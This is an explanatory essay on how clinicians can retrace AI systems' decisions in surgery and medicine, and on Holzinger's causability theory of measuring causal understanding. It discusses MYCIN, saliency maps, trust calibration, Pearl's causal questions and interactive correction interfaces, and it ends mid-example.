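# How clinicians can retrace an AI system's decisions, and how causal reasoning by clinician and machine is measured

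## Background: machine decisions in surgery and three kinds of causal question

Surgeons have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that estimate a patient's risk before an operation, mark anatomy on the live video during it, and review the recording afterwards. Many of these systems are deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings adjusted on past cases rather than from rules written by a person. A clinician who acts on an output may need to retrace it, which means following on demand the steps from the data the machine received to the output it gave, and reproducing that output. The clinician may also need to know whether the output rests on the right causes, because even when every step is documented, the conclusion may depend on a coincidence in old records.

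In pituitary surgery, the surgeon works through the nose with an endoscope and opens the sella, the bony pocket that holds the pituitary gland. The carotid arteries run on either side, and cutting one can kill the patient. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery*, tested a system that outlines the sella and the carotids on a second monitor when the surgeon presses a foot pedal. Its first version outlined only the sella, and in the first operation part of that "go" zone overlapped a carotid. The surgeon has seconds to accept or reject such an outline. Knowledge of anatomy, image guidance and a Doppler probe help the surgeon judge it, but the outline doesn't show why the system drew it there.

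### Outputs before, during and after an operation

Before an operation, an AI system usually produces a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a proposed treatment. Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Algorithm*, describe a hospital's own model for hip surgery that predicted adverse outcomes with an area under the curve of 0.81, against 0.63 for the anaesthetists' standard physical-status score. (This measure is the chance that the model ranks a patient who had a bad outcome above one who did not; guessing gives 0.5.) Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2025), in *Can surgeons trust AI?*, imagine a surgeon asking which features matter most for the survival of a patient due for surgery the next day. At this stage the surgeon has hours or days to question the system's answer, repeat a measurement and discuss the result with the patient.

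Clinicians have less time during the operation, though how much less varies widely by output. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* covers a warning of low blood pressure, a network that classifies brain tumour tissue within 2.5 minutes, and an on-screen prompt for gallbladder removal that appears while the dissection remains unsafe. The network behind that prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 72% (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe views), so a surgeon would often have good reason to question it. *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery* lists other tools that recognise the current step and the instruments in view, and estimate the remaining operating time.

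Video outlines are the hardest to explain because the explanation has to keep up with the outline. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Esophagectomy*, a systematic review, researchers generally call a model "real-time" when it processes about 25 to 40 frames a second, or one frame in under 50 milliseconds, and most of them measured this on recorded video, not during live operations. Lopes and colleagues note that some common explanation methods need too much computation to keep up, and that surgeons in the middle of a procedure get more from an overlay or a comparison with a past case than from mathematics or text.

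After an operation, clinicians are usually under less time pressure. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery* lists quality assessment, structured data and teaching feedback among the uses of automated video analysis after pituitary operations. At a debriefing, a team can replay an alert and discuss it without a time limit. A warning that a patient on the ward is deteriorating is an exception, because someone has to act on it soon.

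How much surgeons use AI is less clear than the number of publications suggests. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* (Alghoul, Awad and colleagues, 2026) included 55 sources, of which only eight were primary studies and the rest were reviews. Among applications tied to a single stage, those for use before surgery were the most common. Fewer were for use during surgery, when clinicians have the least time to consider an explanation.

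### Why MYCIN could print its reasoning and a deep network cannot

Retracing an AI system's decisions was easier when people wrote its rules. MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It was not designed for surgery, and clinicians never used it in routine care, but its explanations remain a useful standard of comparison.

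Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN worked in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each rule had the form "if these findings hold, then there is evidence of this strength for that conclusion". Rule writers assembled the rules from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, to the rules that could settle it, and then to the facts those rules required. As it worked, it stored a "history tree" that recorded each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which clause had failed.

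A user could query the tree at any point by typing WHY or HOW. In the printed example, the user types WHY when asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The reply is that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three established facts (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) and then gives the rule that if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*. A second WHY moves up one goal, to the organism's identity. HOW moves down the tree. When the user asks how MYCIN established the oxygen finding, the reply names the rule it used. For the gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question the user had answered.

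That almost completely solves the problem of retracing, but it falls well short as a source of causal understanding. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule stops the program from prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug deposits in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Another rule links steroid treatment to certain gut bacteria as a cause of meningitis but omits the step that connects them. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN could print these rules on request but could not justify them. The order of its questions also often had no medical meaning, because the program tried rules in the order in which they had been entered.

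Clancey observes that physicians he asked to justify rules they believed and followed very often could not do so either, which should temper any comparison with human experts.

Engineers can log every arithmetical step a deep network takes between an image and an outline, and can normally reproduce the result with the same settings and input, but they cannot print the log as a list of reasons. MYCIN's intermediate results had names, such as "gram stain" or "category", because a person had put them there, whereas a network's are long lists of numbers, and training determined what each number contributes. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, point out that people can directly take in images, text and anything of up to three dimensions, but not abstract spaces with more. Brandenburg and colleagues hold that the many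 layers of these networks make it hardly possible for a person to understand their conclusions fully. Some researchers try to recover nameable concepts from inside trained networks, but somebody then has to check the resulting explanation against the computation.

### Models interpretable by design and explanations added afterwards

One response is to avoid opaque models and use ones that are interpretable by design, meaning that a clinician can read their workings directly. Examples are a short decision tree or a linear regression, where each patient feature has a visible weight. Holzinger and colleagues accept that there is a tension between interpretability and accuracy, but they also cite work by Rich Caruana and colleagues that suggests it can be small. That work used additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature and from selected pairs of features. On medical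 data covering hundreds of thousands of patients, their accuracy was comparable to that of the best opaque methods. It remains unsettled whether this holds for surgical video, because a single pixel, unlike age or a laboratory value, has no clinical meaning.

The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. LIME, a widely used method for doing this, makes many small changes to one patient's data, records how the model's output shifts, and fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for data close to that patient's. The clinician reads this simple model as the explanation, so its value depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the complex model computed. Lopes and colleagues warn that LIME's results can be unstable, depending on which small changes it tries.

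Several forms of explanation recur in surgery. A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the image regions that most influenced a model's output. Brandenburg and colleagues suggest one for a model that assesses whether a surgeon has removed all the relevant lymph nodes during an oesophageal operation, so that the surgeon can see which structures the assessment depends on. An example-based explanation retrieves similar past patients. For a surgeon weighing the risk of liver failure after a major liver resection, it could also show whether the model's predictions for those patients were correct.

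A certainty display shows the model's confidence as a number or a coloured overlay. The pituitary system shows "Sella: 92%", for example, which is the average of the model's probabilities across the outlined region. Khan and colleagues stress that this figure does not measure accuracy, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. The figure also cannot cover anatomy that the camera misses. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of gallbladder surgery, warns that recognising visible structures is different from knowing the whole anatomy, since a bile duct may be hidden, inflamed or outside the field of view.

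A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For example, the model would have recommended a different operation if the tumour had been further from the aorta. This answers a "what if" question about the model, but not necessarily one about the patient.

### Over-reliance and trust calibration

An explanation can make a clinician more confident without making them more accurate. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. The opposite error is rejecting good advice. Lopes and colleagues report that surgeons who receive outputs without context or explanation may either distrust the system or defer to it.

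Trust calibration is the match between how far a user relies on a system and how often it is right. An average can hide a poor match. For example, a surgeon who accepts 90% of the outlines from a system that is right 90% of the time may have accepted every wrong outline and rejected only correct ones. In the operating room, it matters whether the surgeon trusts the system less in the particular cases where it is wrong.

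*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a 2026 preprint by Hudson, Khan and colleagues, describes an online study that randomised 70 clinicians, of whom 64 finished, to one of two AI systems. The basic system outlined the sella on video clips, and the enhanced one added background on the model and labels for the reliability of each outline. On the clip where the AI did best, median trust was 5.00 on a seven-point scale in both groups. On the clip where it did worst, median trust was 3.00 in the enhanced group and 3.67 in the basic group, a modest difference in the right direction. The study cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the background information, and trust was self-reported. The clinicians' accuracy in marking the sella did not differ significantly between the groups on either clip.

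### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three kinds, which give "the right causes" a more exact meaning. Association questions are about what goes with what, intervention questions are about what happens if we act, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened had we acted otherwise. For the same patients, different kinds of question can have opposite answers, as the following invented example shows.

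In a hypothetical group of 1,000 surgical patients, half have severe disease and half have mild. Surgeons give a preventive treatment to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, then count complications.

| Invented data | Patients | Complications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

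Association compares everyone who had the treatment with everyone who did not. Complications occurred in 125 of the 500 treated patients (25%) and 80 of the 500 untreated patients (16%). In the records, then, treated patients fared worse.

Intervention asks what the rate would be if surgeons treated everybody. Within each severity group the treatment helps: it lowers the rate from 40% to 30% in severe disease and from 10% to 5% in mild disease. The raw comparison hides this because 80% of the treated patients were severe, against 20% of the untreated. To remove the distortion, one weights each group's rate by its share of all patients, which is one half. Writing do(treat) for a policy that sets the treatment for everyone, the calculation is:

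P(complication | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

P(complication | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Treating everyone would give a rate of 17.5%, compared with 25% if nobody had the treatment. This calculation assumes that severity is the only thing that influences both the choice of treatment and the risk of a complication. If surgeons also withheld the treatment from frail patients, and frailty raised the risk, these figures would be wrong, and a reader could not tell from the table.

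The counterfactual question concerns one person. A patient with severe disease went untreated and had the complication. Would treatment have prevented it? Of every 100 such patients, 40 have the complication without treatment and 30 would have it with treatment. If treatment never causes the complication, the 30 who would have it despite treatment are all among the 40 who have it without treatment, and treatment would have spared the other 10. The probability that treatment would have prevented this patient's complication is therefore 10 out of 40, or 25%.

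The answer depends on that last assumption. Without it, the treatment might have spared all 40 and harmed 30 of the remaining 60, which also produces rates of 40% and 30%. The patient would then certainly have escaped. The data allow any probability from 25% to 100%, and even a perfect randomised trial could not narrow the range, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment.

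If a hospital trains a model on these records but never recorded severity, the model will predict a 25% risk for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones. A counterfactual explanation of its output for a treated patient would be that the predicted risk falls to 16% if the entry for treatment changes to "no". This describes the model accurately, but a surgeon who followed it and withheld treatment from a patient with severe disease would raise that patient's risk from 30% to 40%.

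## Causability: a theory of what the clinician should come to understand

The counterfactual explanation in the last example described the model accurately, but a surgeon who followed it would still have harmed a patient. Holzinger and colleagues proposed causability in 2019 to describe what such an explanation lacks. Their premise is that experts who work with AI systems must remain able to understand and retrace a machine's decision on demand, even when the machine contributes a large part of it. They concede that many problems may not need everything explained all the time. A surgeon, for example, doesn't have to read a justification for every video frame, but must be able to get one.

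Most tools for this purpose highlight the inputs that influenced the output. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, calls them "excellent pre-processing steps" but says researchers must develop them further before a medical expert can understand the causality of what a network has learned and use it in a decision. A network learns which features are associated with an outcome. A heatmap shows which of those features influenced the network's output in one case, but the clinician still has to guess whether any of them caused the outcome.

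The 2019 theory covers only the explanations that physicians give each other in medical reports. It excludes explanation for teaching and explanation in the strict sense used in the philosophy of science. This standard is fairly modest, because colleagues share most of their knowledge and usually need only a short account. MYCIN's rules failed as teaching material partly because students could not supply the missing reasons themselves.

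### Explainability as a property of the system, causability as a property of the person

In this theory, explainability is a technical property of a system. An explainable system highlights the parts of its data and model that contributed to its accuracy in training or to a particular prediction. This definition does not refer to how a human expert thinks about the subject. Causability is the extent to which an explanation brings a human expert to a specified level of causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a given context of use. The group modelled the term on usability, because causability is meant to measure the quality of an explanation as usability measures the quality of use.

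By Holzinger and colleagues' own definition, the extent of understanding depends on the explanation, the reader and the setting together, so they are only partly right to call causability a property of a person. The same heatmap might give an experienced liver surgeon a good causal understanding at a debriefing but give a trainee almost none during an operation. A causability score therefore applies to a particular combination of the three and may not carry over from one group of surgeons to another.

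To illustrate the definition's three criteria, suppose a surgeon asks why a model predicts a high risk of liver failure after a resection.

The group describes effectiveness as whether the explanation describes the machine's statement in adequate detail. "High risk because of laboratory values" would be too coarse to act on, and a list of 200 weighted features would be too detailed. Efficiency is whether the explanation does this with minimal time and effort. A surgeon controlling a bleed does not have the ten minutes that a surgeon in clinic can spend on an explanation. Only the surgeon can report satisfaction, which is how satisfactory the explanation was for the decision-making process.

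None of these descriptions requires the surgeon's belief to be true. An explanation could have the right amount of detail, take five seconds to read, please the surgeon and still leave a false idea of what causes the risk. The only safeguard in the definition is the phrase "specified level of causal understanding", so somebody has to specify the level in advance and then test whether the surgeon reached it. The group takes its levels from Pearl's three kinds of causal question and gives medical examples: what a feature on a tissue slide indicates about a disease, whether a treatment will cure the patient, and whether the treatment was what cured the patient. They want methods to measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction at each level, which would make nine measurements. The 2019 theory does not supply those methods, and the group's first instrument was a short questionnaire, the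 System Causability Scale.

### The formal scheme: statements, models and ground truth

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, put the theory into symbols. A human or a machine makes a statement s, for example "this region is the sella", and the statement is a function of three things:

s = f(r, k, c)

Here r stands for the representations of some unknown fact about the patient, k for pre-existing knowledge and c for the context. In pituitary surgery, an unknown fact might be where a carotid artery runs behind the bone. Applied to the outlining system from the previous section, the scheme looks roughly like this:

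| Part of the scheme | Machine | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| r, representation | The current video frame, as pixel values | The same view, plus scans and the Doppler signal |
| k, prior knowledge | Numerical settings learned from past videos | Anatomy, training and experience, some of it tacit |
| c, context | The hardware and software running the network | The operating room and the stage of the operation |

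To retrace the machine's statement under this scheme, an engineer needs the same r, k and c, which are the stored frame, the exact version of the network and the settings it ran with. Nobody can do this for the surgeon, whose knowledge and attention at the time can't be recreated. The scheme also helps to find the source of a disagreement. If the surgeon and the machine place the sella differently, they had different data, knowledge or circumstances, or they combined them differently. A surgeon who heard an artery on the Doppler probe had data that the network lacked, and has a good reason to overrule it.

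Each statement is based on a model of the relevant part of the world. The surgeon's is a human model and the network's is a machine model, and both are meant to represent the ground truth, which is the patient's actual condition. Ideally, the two models would coincide, the two statements would be identical and match the ground truth, and an explanation would highlight the parts of the model that produced the statement. Holzinger and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that ground truth is not always well defined, especially in diagnosis. The second is that human scientific models often describe causal mechanisms, whereas today's successful machine models typically use correlation, similarity and distance.

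For this reason the causability of a machine's explanation is harder to measure than that of a person's. A person's explanation refers to a human model by definition. With a machine, either its own model must be causal, which most are not, or somebody must define a mapping from the machine's model to the human one. (In stating the first of these conditions, the paper prints the symbol for the human model, but it adds that most machine-learning algorithms fail the condition, which makes sense only for the machine's.)

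Holzinger compares this mapping to finding similar areas on two completely different maps. For the pituitary system, it would have to link patterns of numbers inside the network to things a surgeon can name, such as the bone over the carotid. He adds that even a good mapping does not guarantee understanding, which also depends on what the reader already knows and expects. Two approaches are still only proposals. The first, from the 2019 theory, is to write down a structural causal model of how experts decide, which is a set of equations describing what influences what, and to map its features to those of a network. The second, which Holzinger suggested later, is to build a decision tree from the smaller set of features that experts use and treat it as a benchmark for the opaque model's reliability.

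Most existing explanation methods do not provide such a mapping. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations for any trained model. They concluded that current algorithms are not based on a formal theory of causation and so cannot promote causability. In their judgement, these algorithms often present a spurious correlation as a "what if" sentence.

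The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Holzinger replies that this would mean giving up the methods that currently perform best. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, Rudin believes that an interpretable model could in principle replace any opaque one, while the philosopher Alex John London objects that interpretable models often take far longer to train. Whoever is right about performance, an interpretable model is not necessarily a causal one. A simple regression fitted to the invented surgical records with severity left out would be easy to read but just as misleading as an opaque model.

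### A pathologist's explanation and a network's

Holzinger and colleagues illustrate their theory with a case from pathology. An experienced pathologist examined a liver biopsy and diagnosed steatohepatitis, an inflamed fatty liver, with mild scarring. The pathologist wrote that the appearance fitted an alcoholic cause and ended the report with a question for the treating physicians: "History of alcohol abuse?"

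When the researchers asked which features had been relevant, the pathologist listed twelve findings. Some were abnormal, such as ballooned liver cells with characteristic protein clumps inside and inflammatory cells around them, or fat in an estimated 30% of the tissue. Others were normal, such as the preserved architecture of the liver lobules. When the researchers asked for the general procedure, the pathologist described an examination that starts with the number and size of the specimens and then moves from low to high magnification, and listed the possible values for each feature.

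The paper presents the case alongside a general survey of ways to interpret deep networks, but it reports no network's output for this biopsy. The methods it surveys include estimating a network's uncertainty, attributing its output to parts of the input, and generating a prototype, which is a typical input for a given class. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives a better idea of what the machine's side of the comparison would look like. It describes networks that detect tumour tissue in slides of skin, breast and lung cancer. The researchers traced each output back to individual pixels and displayed the result as a heatmap, which let them check whether the networks relied on features that made sense to experts and find hidden biases in the data.

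A heatmap could show only part of what is on the pathologist's list. It could colour the ballooned cells, but it has no obvious way to show that the lobules are intact, which is evidence against cirrhosis, or that somebody should ask the patient about alcohol.

The pathologist's list is also less causal than the theory suggests, because it leaves out the weights of the findings and which change caused which. The authors write that the expert's model contains these weights and causal relations, acquired through training and experience. A colleague with similar training can fill them in when reading the list. So to some extent the pathologist also highlights relevant features, and the causal understanding comes from a reader who already has most of it. A fair test of an explanation would have to measure what the clinician understood before seeing it.

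### Two meanings of "why"

A surgeon who asks "why?" about a machine's output may want to know why the machine gave that output or why the patient has the condition. In the scheme's terms, the first question is about the machine's model and the second is about the ground truth.

An example from skin surgery shows the difference between them. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) mentions a model for recognising melanoma in magnified images of the skin. Its predictions were associated with surgical skin markings, the ink lines that clinicians draw around a lesion. A likely reason is that clinicians more often mark lesions they already suspect, so ink and melanoma tended to appear together in the training images.

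Suppose such a model labels a marked mole as melanoma and its saliency map highlights the ink. The map may correctly explain the model's output, because the ink did raise the score, but it is the wrong explanation of why the patient has melanoma, or even of why anyone should think so. The ink does not cause cancer; it is there because a clinician found the mole suspicious. Wiping it off might lower the model's score but would not make the mole any less dangerous.

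The map exposes this error, and surgeons can easily catch it because they all know what ink is. Such an error is much harder to catch when the highlighted feature is medically plausible. A model might give weight to an earlier treatment, a drug or a laboratory value that merely accompanies severe disease, and a surgeon could easily mistake it for a cause.

An explanation can also be medically sound but wrong about how the model reached its decision. Plass and colleagues warn that someone could misuse an added explanation to attribute an AI decision to a feature that is irrelevant but acceptable to the reader. For the marked mole, the explanation might cite an irregular border when the model had used the ink. The surgeon would find this convincing, because irregular borders do suggest melanoma, and would learn nothing about the fault. A clinician's agreement with an explanation is therefore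 weak evidence that it matches the model's computation, and even an explanation that does match is weak evidence about the patient.

### Experts who cannot explain their own decisions

Philosophers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations from a machine. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers that took a position on AI systems for decision support. In 17, the authors argued that explainability is an ethical requirement, and in 27 that it is not one in general. These counts don't settle the question, but they show that both positions have considerable support. None of the eight papers that dealt with a particular medical field was about surgery.

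Much of the case against requiring AI to be explainable goes back to London, who argued in 2019 that the requirement holds machines to a standard medicine does not meet. Physicians have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites estimates that up to two in three patients have a medically unexplained symptom. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* makes the same point about intensive care, where admission decisions often involve intuition or implicit bias. Holzinger and colleagues themselves accept that experts often cannot explain their decisions, as Clancey had found with MYCIN's rules.

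Defenders of a requirement reply that one can at least have a conversation with a human colleague. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* grants that people readily invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, but points out that one can question a person about the parts of a decision that matter. Freyer and colleagues also collected the replies that the evidence for an AI system's performance is more likely to be confounded than the evidence for a drug, and that clinicians can usually offer some useful information about how they decided.

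London's argument seems strong against requiring every clinical AI system to explain itself, but it is weaker against requiring that decisions can be retraced on demand. A surgeon who can't say why a tissue plane looked wrong can still answer "did you see the artery?", but if a machine's operators kept no record of its input, nobody can answer the equivalent question about the machine. The concession about experts also creates a difficulty for the theory of causability, because if experts cannot state their own causal models, it is unclear what a machine's model should be mapped to.

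### Validated accuracy as a substitute for explanation

Users may not need to know how a system works if careful trials show that it is more accurate than the alternatives. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) largely accept this when a physician is treating an individual patient. They think a clinician in a busy intensive care unit may justifiably act on the most accurate tool available, whether or not its data have any causal link to the outcome.

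They also show how a causal explanation can mislead. Dopamine increases urine output, so physicians gave it to prevent acute kidney injury until randomised trials linked it to more kidney injury and higher mortality. Similarly, surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials later showed the theory to be false.

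But accuracy is measured across a group, so knowing that a system is right for 950 of 1,000 patients doesn't help the surgeon find the 50 for whom it is wrong. Pierce and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that accuracy can drop when circumstances change. For example, a model that partly relies on the type of X-ray machine to classify lung disease may do well in one hospital and badly in another. They conclude that accuracy is enough for most decisions about current patients, but that medicine needs causal explanations to improve the care of future patients.

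An accurate system also does nothing for patients if clinicians ignore it. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, examined a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases. In a retrospective study, the system alone recognised more of them, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't. They rarely acted adequately on the alerts, although they knew how well the system had performed. Amann and colleagues suspect that dispatchers didn't trust the system because it raised many false alarms and gave no explanations. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so it can't show that explanations would have helped.

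Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that explaining a decision to the patient is part of proper care, even when the machine is reliable. He would allow opaque systems only for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot" whose accuracy the physician can confirm independently, as with a spellchecker. The second exception is a useful way to divide surgical uses. A surgeon can check an outline of the sella against image guidance and a Doppler signal, but can't check a predicted risk of death before deciding whether to operate. The surgeon therefore needs an explanation more for the risk prediction, and also has more time to read it.

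*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* instead finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously but unconvincing when a human remains in the loop. A human in the loop is a safeguard only if they can notice the machine's errors, and over-reliance on the machine gives some reason to doubt that they can.

### Correlations that clinicians read as causes

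An explanation could mislead clinicians more than having none, since a surgeon without one at least knows that the reasons are missing. Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians who see a plausible explanation may wrongly assume causality, although it describes only correlations and may reflect chance patterns in the training data.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes the opposite side, arguing that even an explanation that only approximates an opaque system can improve the user's functional understanding of it, raise the combined accuracy of clinician and machine, and help the clinician justify a decision. Functional understanding means knowing how the system behaves, which helps answer why it gave a particular output. For example, it is useful for a surgeon to learn that a melanoma model reacts to ink, even though this teaches the surgeon nothing about melanoma.

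Supporters of causability can use this objection as evidence for their view, since they expect explainability alone to lead clinicians to mistake correlations for causes. But their remedy requires a causal machine model or a mapping, and few clinical systems have either. Until that changes, a more modest precaution is to tell clinicians plainly that the explanation describes the model and not the disease.

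### Disputed ground truth

The formal scheme measures statements and explanations against a ground truth, so it is hard to apply where experts disagree about what is true. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is an example from outside surgery. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of algorithms that predict it, which found 44 definitions. Most of the models were described as following the same international standard, yet most interpretations of it left out urine output, the standard's most powerful predictor of patient outcomes. Even a shared definition leaves choices open, such as whether "patient weight" means the measured, estimated or ideal weight. Two models could therefore give opposite answers for the same patient, each with a faithful explanation and each correct by its own definition.

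Their answer is "semantic transparency", which means that developers must state exactly what each term in the data and the output means, and how the software applies that definition. This does not make experts agree, but it tells clinicians what the output means, which they need to know before any explanation of it can help. Some surgical outputs need this much more than others. A predicted death or reoperation either happens or doesn't, but "unsafe dissection" and "complete removal of the relevant lymph nodes" are expert judgements, and a model trained on one group's judgements may be wrong by another group's standards.

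## Interfaces that let a clinician question and correct a machine

Most explanation tools in medicine only display a heatmap or a list of features. According to *From black-box prediction to transparent insight* (2026), a review of liver-cancer research, current systems mostly send information one way and interact little with clinical experts. A surgeon who doubts a highlighted region can't correct it or find out what the output would have been without it. In a hypothetical example from the review, a physician responds to a high-risk warning with "Show me cases with similar features that had a good prognosis".

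Researchers have built a few alternatives. Some let the clinician ask for reasons and correct them, some let the clinician change an input and rerun the model, and some divide the model into steps with clinical names. Most are prototypes from fields other than surgery.

### A dialogue that ends in a correction

*Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020) describes a framework in which explanations go in both directions. The system gives reasons for its output, and the clinician's corrections change the system's rules. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) illustrates the framework with a hypothetical colon cancer example. Pathologists assign the stage pT3 when a tumour has grown past the muscle of the bowel wall and into the fat. They examine tissue that the surgeon has already removed, so they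 have time for a dialogue with the system.

A heatmap can colour the tumour, the muscle and the fat, but it can't show that one has grown through another. The framework therefore uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns readable rules from examples and a store of background facts. If T is the background facts, E⁺ the scans with stage pT3 and E⁻ the scans with other stages, the method looks for a set of rules M such that

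T and M together imply every case in E⁺ and no case in E⁻.

One interaction would go roughly like this:

1. The system classifies a new scan as pT3 and shows the stage.
2. The pathologist accepts it or asks why.
3. The system displays the rule with this scan's details filled in, for example that region A is tumour, region B is fat, and A touches B.
4. The pathologist accepts the explanation or corrects it with a constraint. The constraint can apply to this explanation only ("region B is not fat") or to the whole class ("touching fat is not enough; the tumour must have passed the muscle").
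5. The system adapts its rules to satisfy the constraint and uses them for the next scan.

The pathologist only has to object to one wrong reason at a time, which partly avoids the problem that experts cannot state their own causal models. Bruckert and colleagues cite evidence that experts find it easier to say why a particular example belongs to a diagnostic class than to describe the whole class.

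If the learned rules assigned the stage, the pathologist can retrace the decision completely, as with MYCIN. But the design also allows an opaque network to assign the stages, with the rules learned from its outputs. The rules then only approximate the network and may reach the same stage for different reasons. Correcting them does not change the network unless engineers apply the correction there too.

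Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021) worked out the questioning in more detail in *Explanation as a process*, using a toy program about animals. The program learned that a carnivore tracks down a herbivore and that a herbivore tracks down a plant. A user can ask what "tracks down" means and get both rules, or ask why Bobby tracks down a dandelion and learn that Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. The user can then ask why Bobby is a herbivore, and keep asking until the program reaches a stored fact, for which it can show a picture. The program gets these answers from an "explanatory tree", which it saves while proving the classification, much as MYCIN saved its history tree.

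The method assumes that the examples contain no errors, which is rarely true of medical records. It also treats any statement it cannot derive as false. In gallbladder surgery, for example, a bile duct that nobody had entered in the database would count as absent, when it might only be hidden.

A clinician could also ask "why?" indefinitely. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social-science research on explanation, describes dialogue rules by the philosopher Douglas Walton that allow the exchange to end for practical reasons. Other researchers extended the rules so that a user can pause an explanation to challenge a reason and then resume the explanation. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) proposes a cooperative protocol for reaching both a robust explanation and a decision, which would suit a meeting about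 a patient's treatment better than an operation.

### Controls that change an input and rerun the model

*CLARUS* (2024) presents a platform on which an expert edits a patient's data and sees how the prediction changes. The data form a graph, in which the nodes can represent genes and the lines between them can represent interactions. A graph neural network takes this graph as input and makes the prediction.

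The expert picks a dataset on the CLARUS website and explores a patient's graph, which shows a relevance value for each gene and interaction. An explanation method such as GNNExplainer computes these values. The expert then adds or deletes genes or interactions, guided by the relevance values or by medical knowledge. After editing, the expert can choose "predict" to run the edited graph through the existing model or "retrain" to fit the entire model again on the changed data.

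Suppose the expert deletes the interaction between genes A and B, and the predicted probability of disease falls from 80% to 45%. The expert can conclude that the model's output for this patient depends on that interaction, given everything else in the graph. An unchanged probability would not show that the model ignores the interaction, because another part of the graph might carry the same information. After retraining, the comparison is harder to interpret because both the patient's data and the model have changed.

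The platform accepts only undirected graphs, in which a line between two genes doesn't show which one affects the other, so an expert can't enter the belief that gene A regulates gene B. The paper's abstract describes a working prototype but reports no results from clinicians.

*MiMICRI*, a tool for models that classify heart images, lets users replace parts of one image with parts of another and see the effect on the model's output. Two experts found it more effective and easier to interpret than existing methods. One of them reasoned that if the model were relying only on fat in the abdomen or chest wall, it probably wouldn't matter which part of the heart a user replaced. This is a sensible test, but comments from two experts are little evidence that clinicians in general would think of it.

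What-if controls are probably most useful for finding faults of this kind. Chou and colleagues mention X-ray models that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the picture. If removing the token from the image changes the diagnosis, a user can clearly see that something is wrong without needing a theory of the disease.

### Why an edited input does not show how the patient would respond

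A what-if control changes a number in the computer and calculates a new output. If the surgeon changed the same thing in the patient, other things would change with it. An invented model of the risk of liver failure after a resection illustrates this. It uses the percentage of the liver that the surgeon plans to remove and the percentage that will remain:

risk = 0.2 × removed + 0.3 × (100 − remaining)

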